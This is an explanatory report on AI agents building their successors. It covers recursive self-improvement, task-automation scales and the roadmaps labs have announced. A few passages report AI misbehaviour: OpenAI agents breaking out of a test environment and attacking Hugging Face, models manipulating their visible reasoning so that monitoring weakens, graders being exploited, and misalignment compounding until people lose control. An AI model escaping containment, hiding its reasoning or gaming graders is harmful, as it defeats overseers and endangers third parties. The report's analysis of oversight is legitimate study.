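# AI Agents That Build Their Own Successors: The Labs' Roadmaps and Why This Counts as a Milestone

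## What does it mean for an AI system to build its successor?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A handful of companies, known as labs, make such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Until recently, human researchers and engineers did nearly all of the work of building these models. The labs now give a growing share of it to agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a computing cluster. Several labs say openly that they want agents to do much more of the work, and perhaps eventually all of it.

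A model's successor is the next, more capable model its lab trains. When AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). They disagree about how near RSI is, how fast it would go, and whether it has already started. Much of the last disagreement is about what the term means.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. His paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers* in 1965. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, dates the paper to 1964, the year Good finished the text. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) dates it to 1966.

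Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this "ultraintelligent" machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) quotes his conclusion that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Good's original sentence adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

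*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's argument concerns a feedback process in technological development, which can include agents, people, automated tests and computing clusters. It doesn't require a single program that edits its own code, which is what people often picture. But Good started from a machine that already outperforms every person at every intellectual task. Present agents do some parts of building a successor well and other parts badly, so whether his argument applies to them depends on what that work consists of.

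### How labs make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, typically hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Training sets these weights automatically.

Researchers first test most ideas for better training at small scale. They train one small model with a single change and another without it, then compare the two. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a loop called autoresearch in which an agent does this unaided, keeping only the changes that help. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, it ran 700 overnight experiments on Karpathy's training code. Gains at small scale sometimes vanish at large scale, so labs repeat promising experiments at several sizes before trusting the results.

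Labs can express the value of a change that survives as a "compute multiplier". The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation on his weblog (Willison (2026)). With a 4x multiplier, a lab can train the same model on 25 units of computing power instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 400. Independent gains multiply, so a 4x gain and a 1.5x gain together give 6x.

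To prepare the training data, a lab gathers text, code and images, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind to use. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues describe a system in which a model would manage its own development, starting with the data. The model would first acquire data by collecting existing material, interacting with an environment or generating synthetic examples, and then select the better examples.

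Pretraining is the long run in which the model learns from this mixture. Given a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on many thousands of chips, for weeks or months. A lab can afford only a few runs of this size, so it does much small-scale work first.

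A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant and an even worse agent, so the lab post-trains it. The lab first trains the model on examples of good responses, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. For programming tasks, the grader can be a set of software tests. Designing tasks and graders takes a lot of work, because a model will learn to exploit a faulty grader as readily as it learns the task.

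Labs evaluate the model throughout this process. They measure what it can do, where it fails and whether it could help someone do serious harm, and use the results to guide the release decision and the next round of research. All of this work depends on computing infrastructure, which includes the chips and networks, the software that spreads one training run over thousands of machines, the saved copies (checkpoints) from which a crashed run can restart, and the systems that serve the finished model to customers. If an engineer makes the training software 10% faster, every experiment in the lab effectively gets about 10% more computing power.

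### Sixty tasks and a scale

These stages describe the product's route through the lab more than the staff's daily work, which is what an agent would have to take over. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, is a first attempt to list the tasks in that work. O\*NET is the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each, and economists use it to estimate which jobs automation will affect. It is far too coarse for AI research. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything a lab's staff do.

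Denain and his co-authors list more than sixty tasks in six groups that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an entry in a technology institute's online vocabulary, names the groups as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each group has inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, takes in something like a benchmark with its supporting software and produces a set of results. It is divided into monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the customer-facing service reliable. Monitoring in turn includes tasks such as catching problems during training.

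The paper considers sorting the tasks by pretraining, post-training and inference (the running of a finished model), but rejects this because a task like writing experiment code would appear under every heading. Instead, it splits a task wherever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It also divides tasks more finely where they call for research judgement, often called "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe.

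Each task gets an automation level from 0 to 5 (AL0 to AL5), based on how much current AI automates it. The levels are described below, with invented examples.

| Level | What AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Two team leads settle in a meeting who gets next month's chips |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polish; the work itself stays the same | A researcher asks a chatbot for the name of a statistical test |
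| AL2 | Meaningful help with parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | An engineer writes a data-loading program with an assistant that completes functions, and reads every line |
| AL3 | Large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes most of the scripts for a new benchmark; a researcher picks the questions and fits the scripts together |
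| AL4 | Most of the task, end to end, from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | An agent finds out why a training run became unstable and proposes a fix, which an engineer approves |
| AL5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | An agent watches a run overnight and restarts it from a checkpoint when a machine fails |

The step from AL4 to AL5 matters a great deal for the question of successors because it removes the person who approves the result. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, which is a claim about AL4. According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the company means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision.

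The scale has weaknesses, which its inventors acknowledge. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI publishes the newsletter with a note that its posts give the authors' views, not necessarily the organisation's. More seriously, nobody knows which tasks AI must take over to set off runaway progress. Agents may never need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can pass results to each other another way. Future systems might also improve by methods that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture. Still, the list can already show which part of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

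### One improvement, from idea to adoption

Suppose a lab's filter for web pages is throwing away good technical writing. The case is invented, but the steps are ordinary ones.

In the decide phase, an agent reads the present model's test results and notices weak scores in chemistry. It samples the pages that the filter rejected, finds that the filter treats pages full of formulas as junk, and proposes a new filter. That proposal competes with forty others for the same chips, and a person or an agent has to rank them. If the wrong proposal is chosen, the work that follows is wasted, however well the agent carries it out.

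To design a fair experiment, the agent plans eighteen training runs. It specifies pairs of small models that differ only in the filter, at three sizes and with three random starting points for each size, so that the lab can tell a real gain from luck. It also decides in advance which scores will count. In the build phase, the agent writes the new filter, the pipeline that applies it to billions of pages, and tests for both. It then launches the runs, watches for signs of trouble, and restarts any that crash.

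If the chemistry scores go up, the agent still has to make several checks before it can report a success. The new filter may have let in pages that contain the test questions, which would raise the score without teaching the model anything useful. Scores in other subjects may have fallen. And if the gain shrinks as the test models get larger, it may disappear at full scale.

Finally, the agent writes up the result, recommends adopting the new filter, and submits the change to the lab's data pipeline. At AL4, a person reads the write-up and approves the change. At AL5, the pipeline applies the filter to the successor's data without human approval.

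A lab could easily be at AL4 or AL5 for building and running but at AL1 for deciding, so any single figure for how automated its research is depends on how the tasks are counted and weighted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says improvement is recursive when the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, and that a change to one component need not improve a system's research ability. The lab's better filter means its next model will know more chemistry, but that won't help the model find the next filter. If the rejected pages had been about statistics and programming, the added knowledge might have helped.

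### Four activities under one name

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, argues that the field's vocabulary of "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflates fundamentally different goals. A discussion of AI systems building their successors needs to distinguish four activities.

An agent can improve the software around its model while the model's weights stay frozen. Engineers call this software the harness, and it includes the prompts, the memory, the tools and the rules for what happens next. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes several such systems, including AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that hold up on benchmarks it did not use for tuning. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of modified agents and tests each modification in practice. The modified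 agents take part in the next round of modification, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats as the key transition. These loops can be recursive, but they don't make a successor because none of them trains a new model.

A model can also help to change its own weights. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, lists some standard methods. STaR trains a model on the chains of reasoning it wrote that led to correct answers. Self-Rewarding Language Models use the model's judgments of its own responses as the training signal. The idea predates chatbots. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. But Go is a closed system with fixed rules and a clear reward, as Turing Post observes, and people had designed the training procedure. People also design the procedure in most later methods that change a model's weights, while the model supplies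 data or grades.

When agents help people make the next model, they do ordinary lab work under human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's staff went from writing everything themselves, to pasting short snippets from chatbots into text editors, to using coding agents that write and edit entire files. According to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". The model was used to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, which are real parts of model-making but come late in the cycle. People can stay in charge even when a research system runs the whole experimental loop. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, varies data, model structure and learning algorithms by itself. Yet one of its builders, Xu Weixian, told the Chinese outlet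 36Kr that humans always propose the initial purpose and core ideas, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*.

Anthropic reserves the phrase "full recursive self-improvement" for agents that make the next model alone, and describes such systems as "capable of fully building their own successors". No lab claims to have one. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The finding is limited to disclosed systems because outsiders see only what labs choose to publish.

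"Alone" also needs defining, because a system that directs its own research would still run on chips that people made and power that people supply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this dependence and asks only that anyone who claims autonomy specify where humans remain involved and how much they do. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, argues for a stricter standard in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* He says a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings. If he is right, software agents in a data centre could automate every task on Epoch's list and still be unable to recursively self-improve.

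### Why "begun" depends on the definition

The labs disagree on what recursive self-improvement (RSI) means. According to the Associated Press report, some count any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others mean AI that pursues that improvement fully autonomously. Researchers' definitions span the same range.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines RSI broadly, as AI furthering its own research and development, which yields better systems that further it more. "Self" here means only that the process feeds back into itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) adds the condition that the system must keep its modifications and use the revised version in the next round. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined the term in the 2000s, used a stricter definition. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant improvement in a system's capacity to improve,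 as opposed to its performance on tasks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the same decade, is stricter still, since it may rewrite any part of its code but only after proving that the rewrite helps.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development. A chatbot that corrects an answer and then forgets the correction shows local improvement. One that saves a note and uses it the next week shows persistent adaptation. Recursive development starts only when the system changes the procedure that produces or admits later updates, such as the rule for which notes to keep.

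*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead models the whole research operation, people and machines together, to examine how much of a gain in AI capability comes back as faster research, and after what delay. On that view, watching an agent rewrite its own code reveals little about whether the lab is in a self-improving loop. Severin Field, who interviewed 25 AI researchers, defines RSI by its product in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), as a system good enough at AI development to design its next, more powerful version, which can then do the same.

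Human involvement varies separately, and *CARE* adopts a taxonomy that divides it into three levels. A human is "in the loop" when a person reviews each update, and "on the loop" when updates run automatically but people keep oversight and control deployment. The loop is closed when nobody intervenes. The taxonomy also distinguishes bounded self-improvement, which is judged against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system can also alter the mechanisms that improve it.

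Public statements differ on whether RSI has begun. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", as Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* reported. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* presents the Tokyo company as one of the earliest developers of RSI technology. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's models builds the next, but added that the process was not yet fully automated. Semafor's article says that RSI "may already be underway". Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), denies that today's systems are genuine RSI. In his view, a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the rest, but humans still choose which part of the code the AI should improve.

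These people could agree on every fact and still differ over whether RSI has begun, because they define it differently. If any contribution from AI to the next model counts, RSI began years ago, when researchers first used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press. If RSI requires a system to make and keep a change that alters how the next improvement is made, experimental systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine do this on a small scale. If it requires a sustained process in which each model measurably speeds up the making of the next, a rise in the share of work done by AI isn't enough to establish it, and researchers have to measure the speedup itself. If it requires agents that make successors without human direction, there is no public evidence that it has begun. A claim to have started RSI therefore means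 little unless the speaker says which definition they are using. RSI in either of the last two senses would bear out Good's argument, but evidence for these is also the hardest to get.

### The five levels of "the last AI built by humans"

"The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement", a preprint by Duan and colleagues, tries to replace the yes-or-no question of whether an AI system builds its successor with a series of stages. It went online on 10 September 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. The Chinese researchers come from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among other places, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

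At the first level, an AI carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the second, it chooses how to upgrade itself. At the next two levels, it determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the fifth, it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI. At every level, an improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that fixes one response doesn't qualify. The paper predicts that AI will move through these levels faster in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery, but it gives no timetable.

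Duan and colleagues' levels grade how much of the improvement process the system controls, whereas Epoch's automation levels grade how much of a task AI does. An agent that runs a fixed training recipe every night without supervision is at AL5 for that task on Epoch's scale, but at the first level of Duan and colleagues' scale. Nothing in their scale requires the system to build a new model, and *Compile Once, Run Cheap* claims the first three levels for a system that improves a robot's stored skills.

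The preprint's title refers to the top of the ladder, but Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that there may never be an obvious "last" model that humans built, because the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility rather than a single moment. For the same reason, it is hard to put a date on the milestone of an AI system building its successor. AI systems can take over nearly all the tasks in one phase of the work before they have properly started on another.

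## What have the labs said they will build, and by when?

AI takes over research task by task, so a lab that promises to automate its research should say which tasks it means, how well a system must do them and what people will still do. OpenAI has come closest, naming two systems and setting a month for each, though its definitions leave much unspecified. Anthropic describes the same goal without a date, and Google's leaders say they have already started working towards it. Most other labs have said much less.

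### OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two target dates for the company, September 2026 for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a more capable researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. He described both as internal goals that the company might miss altogether.

*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that by the following March, OpenAI had made the second goal its "North Star" for the next few years. To pursue this goal, it had brought together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, pictured "a whole research lab in a data center", where systems could work indefinitely and as coherently as people do. The intern would handle tasks that take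 a person a few days, and the 2028 system would consist of many agents working together.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had its intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the term as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. The definition is modest because a person picks the problem, states it clearly and directs the work, and only some of the tasks need to be days long. It also sets no minimum success rate, so it covers a system that finishes one such task in five as well as one that finishes nine in ten. OpenAI says that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which the definition allows.

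Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". OpenAI concedes part of this. It calls its measurements preliminary, says it is publishing its methods to help the field move towards shared standards, and wants it and other companies to be required to track their progress towards RSI publicly. But the September claim is still a self-assessment, made against a goal that had no threshold for success.

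The target for March 2028 is less clear. OpenAI's current wording is "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision". The system would advance both deep learning, the technique behind today's models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a more independent system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. An agent that does everything except choose the research question could meet OpenAI's description but not Kahn's.

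Because OpenAI's target includes supervision, it is at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still corrects and approves the work. OpenAI could therefore fully meet its target on time while people still decide what goes into the next model. OpenAI says its staff currently set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It doesn't say which of these jobs it expects to hand over by 2028.

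OpenAI has given no date for full RSI. It says it has yet to work out a safe way of reaching that point with systems that stay aligned. It adds that it can't assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems may be harder to monitor. In its view, the possible benefits of automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI, but it also calls progress towards aligned RSI important for its mission. OpenAI is thus working to a schedule towards a system whose final form it doesn't know how to make safe, and it relies on a promise to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable.

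Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested that promise. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. But its researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI, which reported these figures itself, concludes that discussions of the pace of AI should cover where restricted computing power goes next. The company kept its promise about Astra, but the episode shows that a lab can restrict one model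 without doing much less research.

Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind", on the same day as the company's announcement. According to Kahn, he wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" and that nobody can assume it holds human principles by default. He also warned that chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes as it works to check what it is trying to do, is losing its value. The newest models can manipulate that text, and they sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any. He sees the main difficulty in automating AI research as doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". This is in tension with the lab in a data centre that he described in March, because the longer such a lab runs by itself, the more its supervisors depend on the monitoring he expects to weaken.

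### Anthropic

Anthropic describes its own history in five stages. The first three, described earlier, run from code written by hand in 2021 to the coding agents of 2025–2026. In the fourth, which it labels "today", agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the fifth, which it calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves, and Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude. Anthropic dates this stage "20XX?".

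Anthropic says that the fifth stage, recursive self-improvement, is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It doesn't call this stage a goal, but it is partly responsible for the trend behind its forecast, since it chooses how much of its development work to delegate.

Anthropic's staff don't all use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) the same way. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told TIME that RSI "in the broadest sense" is already happening, as Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports. The company's own publication, which uses a much stricter definition, says "We are not there yet".

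Anthropic then describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, and the exponential curves in Anthropic's data turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. Perhaps more data and computing power can't produce a great researcher's judgement, and progress has to wait for a new idea to replace the Transformer, the architecture that all current frontier models use. Or chip production, the electricity grid or a sudden supply shock may limit progress. Even then, Anthropic expects large changes as today's models spread through the economy, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

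Anthropic thinks AI progress is unlikely to level off because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve without a bend. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, since the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential and we can't tell from it how far away the bend is. It is still evidence against the claim that a slowdown has already begun.

The second future is the one Anthropic considers likely. AI development becomes substantially automated, but people still set research directions and judge results. A 100-person company could do the work of an organisation of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic notes that the same productivity could help a government watch its whole population, or a campaign manipulate each person individually.

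Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster, limits this future. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If agents did nine-tenths of a lab's work instantly and the last tenth still moved at human speed, the lab would work ten times as fast, and better agents could raise that figure only by taking over some of the last tenth. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Agents now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

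In the third future, AI systems become capable of full RSI and begin to build their successors. The pace would then depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly the systems find ways to use it better. People would mostly oversee and verify the output of a growing "virtual lab". Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment. Models might solve alignment problems that people have been unable to solve, or have the wisdom to halt development if they can't. But the occasional misalignment in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people might fail to build the tools they would need to tell which of these is happening.

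Even in this case, Anthropic expects much of life to continue at its usual pace. However intelligent AI becomes, seeing the effects of taking a drug for decades will still take decades, and elections still can't be held before the constitution allows them. Anthropic calls the third future plausible if trends continue but gives no probability for it. The second and third futures differ mainly in who sets the research direction, and Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals.

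### Google

Google's leaders talk about recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a process that has started. On 14 October 2026, Google released a video of a round table about its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. In it, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted by the pseudonymous blogger therandomarchivist in a piece titled *2027*. The Indonesian news article *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026) reports that researchers and models now work together to make the next version.

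According to therandomarchivist, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said on Alphabet's 28 October earnings call that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. He expected recursive self-improvement (RSI) to speed this up further over the next twelve months.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had given a more cautious assessment in its safety report on Argon. A Russian technology site compared the two in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google claims self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration"). DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now. Brin's remark is compatible with these findings, because models can do much of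 the work on their successors without speeding up the lab as a whole if something else limits its progress. Pichai's claim is harder to reconcile with them, although a company can train and release models faster without making discoveries faster.

According to the same article, people at DeepMind remain central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why training goes wrong. They also review the agents' code changes before release. Vihan Jain, who leads RSI and AI for science there, suggested that one sign of the process accelerating would be the post-training team asking for a quota of Argon instead of chips. The team would then be treating the model's labour as scarcer than computing power. An outsider with access to Google's internal requests could check for this change.

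None of these statements gives a date for a Gemini model that builds its successor without people. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", which is less specific than March 2028.

### Other companies

Elon Musk has said that each xAI model builds the next, though not yet fully automatically. His remark doesn't specify how much of the building xAI's engineers still do. The Associated Press survey in the Los Angeles Times describes xAI, OpenAI and Microsoft as having competing visions of AI development that becomes more automated while people "supposedly" supervise it.

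Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in November 2025 for a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and works for people. That standard applies to the finished system and leaves largely open how much of the development work Microsoft would give to AI. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg reported "glimpses" of self-improvement at Meta and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He published no measurement with the statement, so outsiders can't tell what he had seen.

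Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the clearest statement from a Chinese company in September 2025. He described a last stage of AI development, "self-iteration", in which models could build their own training infrastructure, improve their own data pipelines and upgrade their own architecture. Those are several of the jobs in a lab, but he presented this as a general direction and gave no deadline. ByteDance researchers helped write the five-level scheme in "The Last AI Built by Humans", but a preprint doesn't commit their employer to anything. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, calls itself one of the earliest developers of RSI technology, though this is mainly a claim about its past work.

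Several start-ups work solely on recursive self-improvement. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). On its website, the company describes itself as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a critique of the field, quotes that line and lists Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop among the other start-ups. Discovery Loop says it plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures. Google supplies the company with backing and computing power, which gives Google a stake in this approach outside its own lab.

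### How the labs organise the work

Two of the large labs now have someone in charge of RSI. Jain leads it at Google DeepMind, and Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead it at OpenAI, according to Axios. Labs don't usually appoint a head of something they consider a distant possibility, though the titles alone don't show how many people or chips each leader has.

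*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on 14 October 2026, describes a new study as a rare look at how AI companies are trying to build self-improving AI. The study is very probably the report published that week by Gladstone AI, a US firm that advises on AI security risks. Gladstone interviewed researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Most of them thought RSI might begin within three to twelve months, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声：AI 正开始“自己造自己*. The Russian article on Google gives the same range, but for full RSI, and adds that the researchers thought it could come sooner if governments don't intervene.

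Those months run from January to October 2027. OpenAI's deadline for a researcher that still works under supervision is five months after that period ends. If the interviewees meant RSI without human direction, they expect the harder goal to be reached before OpenAI's date for the easier one. They may have been using a looser definition, as Hubinger was, or OpenAI may have set a date it expects to beat. The interviews are better evidence of the mood inside the labs than of when any particular system will exist.

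### Why the labs want it

OpenAI argues that automated research can make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that people everywhere can benefit from it. Agents would do this by finding more of the compute multipliers described earlier. Anthropic expects broader benefits, because a system that can do AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

Critics object to this for opposite reasons. John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, told the Associated Press that earlier attempts to have models train and improve AI systems had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. If that continues, the savings will be modest. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He thinks the labs are now much closer to the big leaps. He told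 the Los Angeles Times that AI works far faster than people do, so the process speeds up as AI does more of it.

In response to doubts like Thickstun's, Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that work, it says, so they can bring costs down without creative leaps. In response to worries like Aguirre's, OpenAI says that the benefits don't settle how fast to go, and that whether and how to proceed should depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices". But it names no law, vote or public body whose decision it would count as such a choice. One possible candidate is a bill to ban self-improving AI, which Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced in September 2026. OpenAI has asked for something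 different, that the United States lead the development of global standards.

For people who already worry about AI, the most important argument is that automation could make AI safer. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Such systems could also help secure critical infrastructure and defend it against dangerous agents. Pachocki sees the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

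Kahn calls this circular, because the remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. He also reports that many safety experts fear RSI because alignment may not advance as fast as other capabilities. But the argument isn't entirely circular, because people can use safety research from a system they don't trust if they can check the results themselves. For example, they can test a software patch against the attack it is meant to stop. A claim that the next model has no hidden aims is much harder to check, and Pachocki's own warning about monitoring weakens his case on this point.

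Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, and the agents did better than two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. So far, this supports the labs' hopes only for safety problems that people can state precisely and score.

Using AI agents as safety researchers also creates a risk. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside a lab have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems, and an agent that works on alignment would be a good target. OpenAI responds to general doubts about safety by promising to slow down or stop. Pachocki adds that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed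 for much longer". He concedes much of what the critics say but does not change the timetable for 2028.

Competition helps explain why the labs go ahead despite these admissions. Anthropic says slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But if the cautious labs slow down and the least cautious catch up, everyone could be less safe. A pause by one lab would do little more than change which company is ahead.

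Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic, wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* quotes his post. The competition argument is that it would be worse to let someone else build this technology first. Every lab can make that argument about the others, and each lab that acts on it gives the rest more reason to do the same, which fits Coxon's charge. The argument also gives no reason to think self-improving superintelligence is worth building in the first place.

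Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if each could verify that the others had done so. No system for such verification exists yet, so this offer doesn't currently oblige Anthropic to do anything differently. Anthropic says it will do research towards such a system.

### The targets compared

The last column of the table lists what each company has offered to support its statements. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by labs or leading hardware vendors on how much research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

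| Lab | Target or claim | Date | Role left to people | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026; declared reached on 6 September | Choose and define the tasks, direct the work | Its own data on agent use and task success |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Supervise; who chooses the questions is unclear | The company's statement that it is making "strong progress" |
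| OpenAI | Aligned, full RSI | No date | Decide whether and how to proceed | None; the company says it doesn't yet know how to do this safely |
| Anthropic | "Closing the loop", which it calls possible but not inevitable | "20XX?" | Set directions and judge results in the future it thinks likely; oversee and verify under full RSI | Its own data on code, staff estimates and experiments, plus public benchmarks |
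| Google | Gemini models that help to make the next Gemini | Started, according to Brin; Pichai expects more speed within twelve months of October 2026 | Choose directions, design experiments, diagnose training problems, review code | Executives' remarks; DeepMind's safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration |
| xAI | Each model builds the next | Under way but not fully automated in March 2026 | Unclear | Musk's statement |
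| Meta | AI systems that improve themselves | "Glimpses" by July 2025 | Unclear | Zuckerberg's statement |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | No date | Keep the system within limits | A statement of principles |
| Alibaba | "Self-iteration" as the last stage of AI development | No date | Unclear | Wu's speech |
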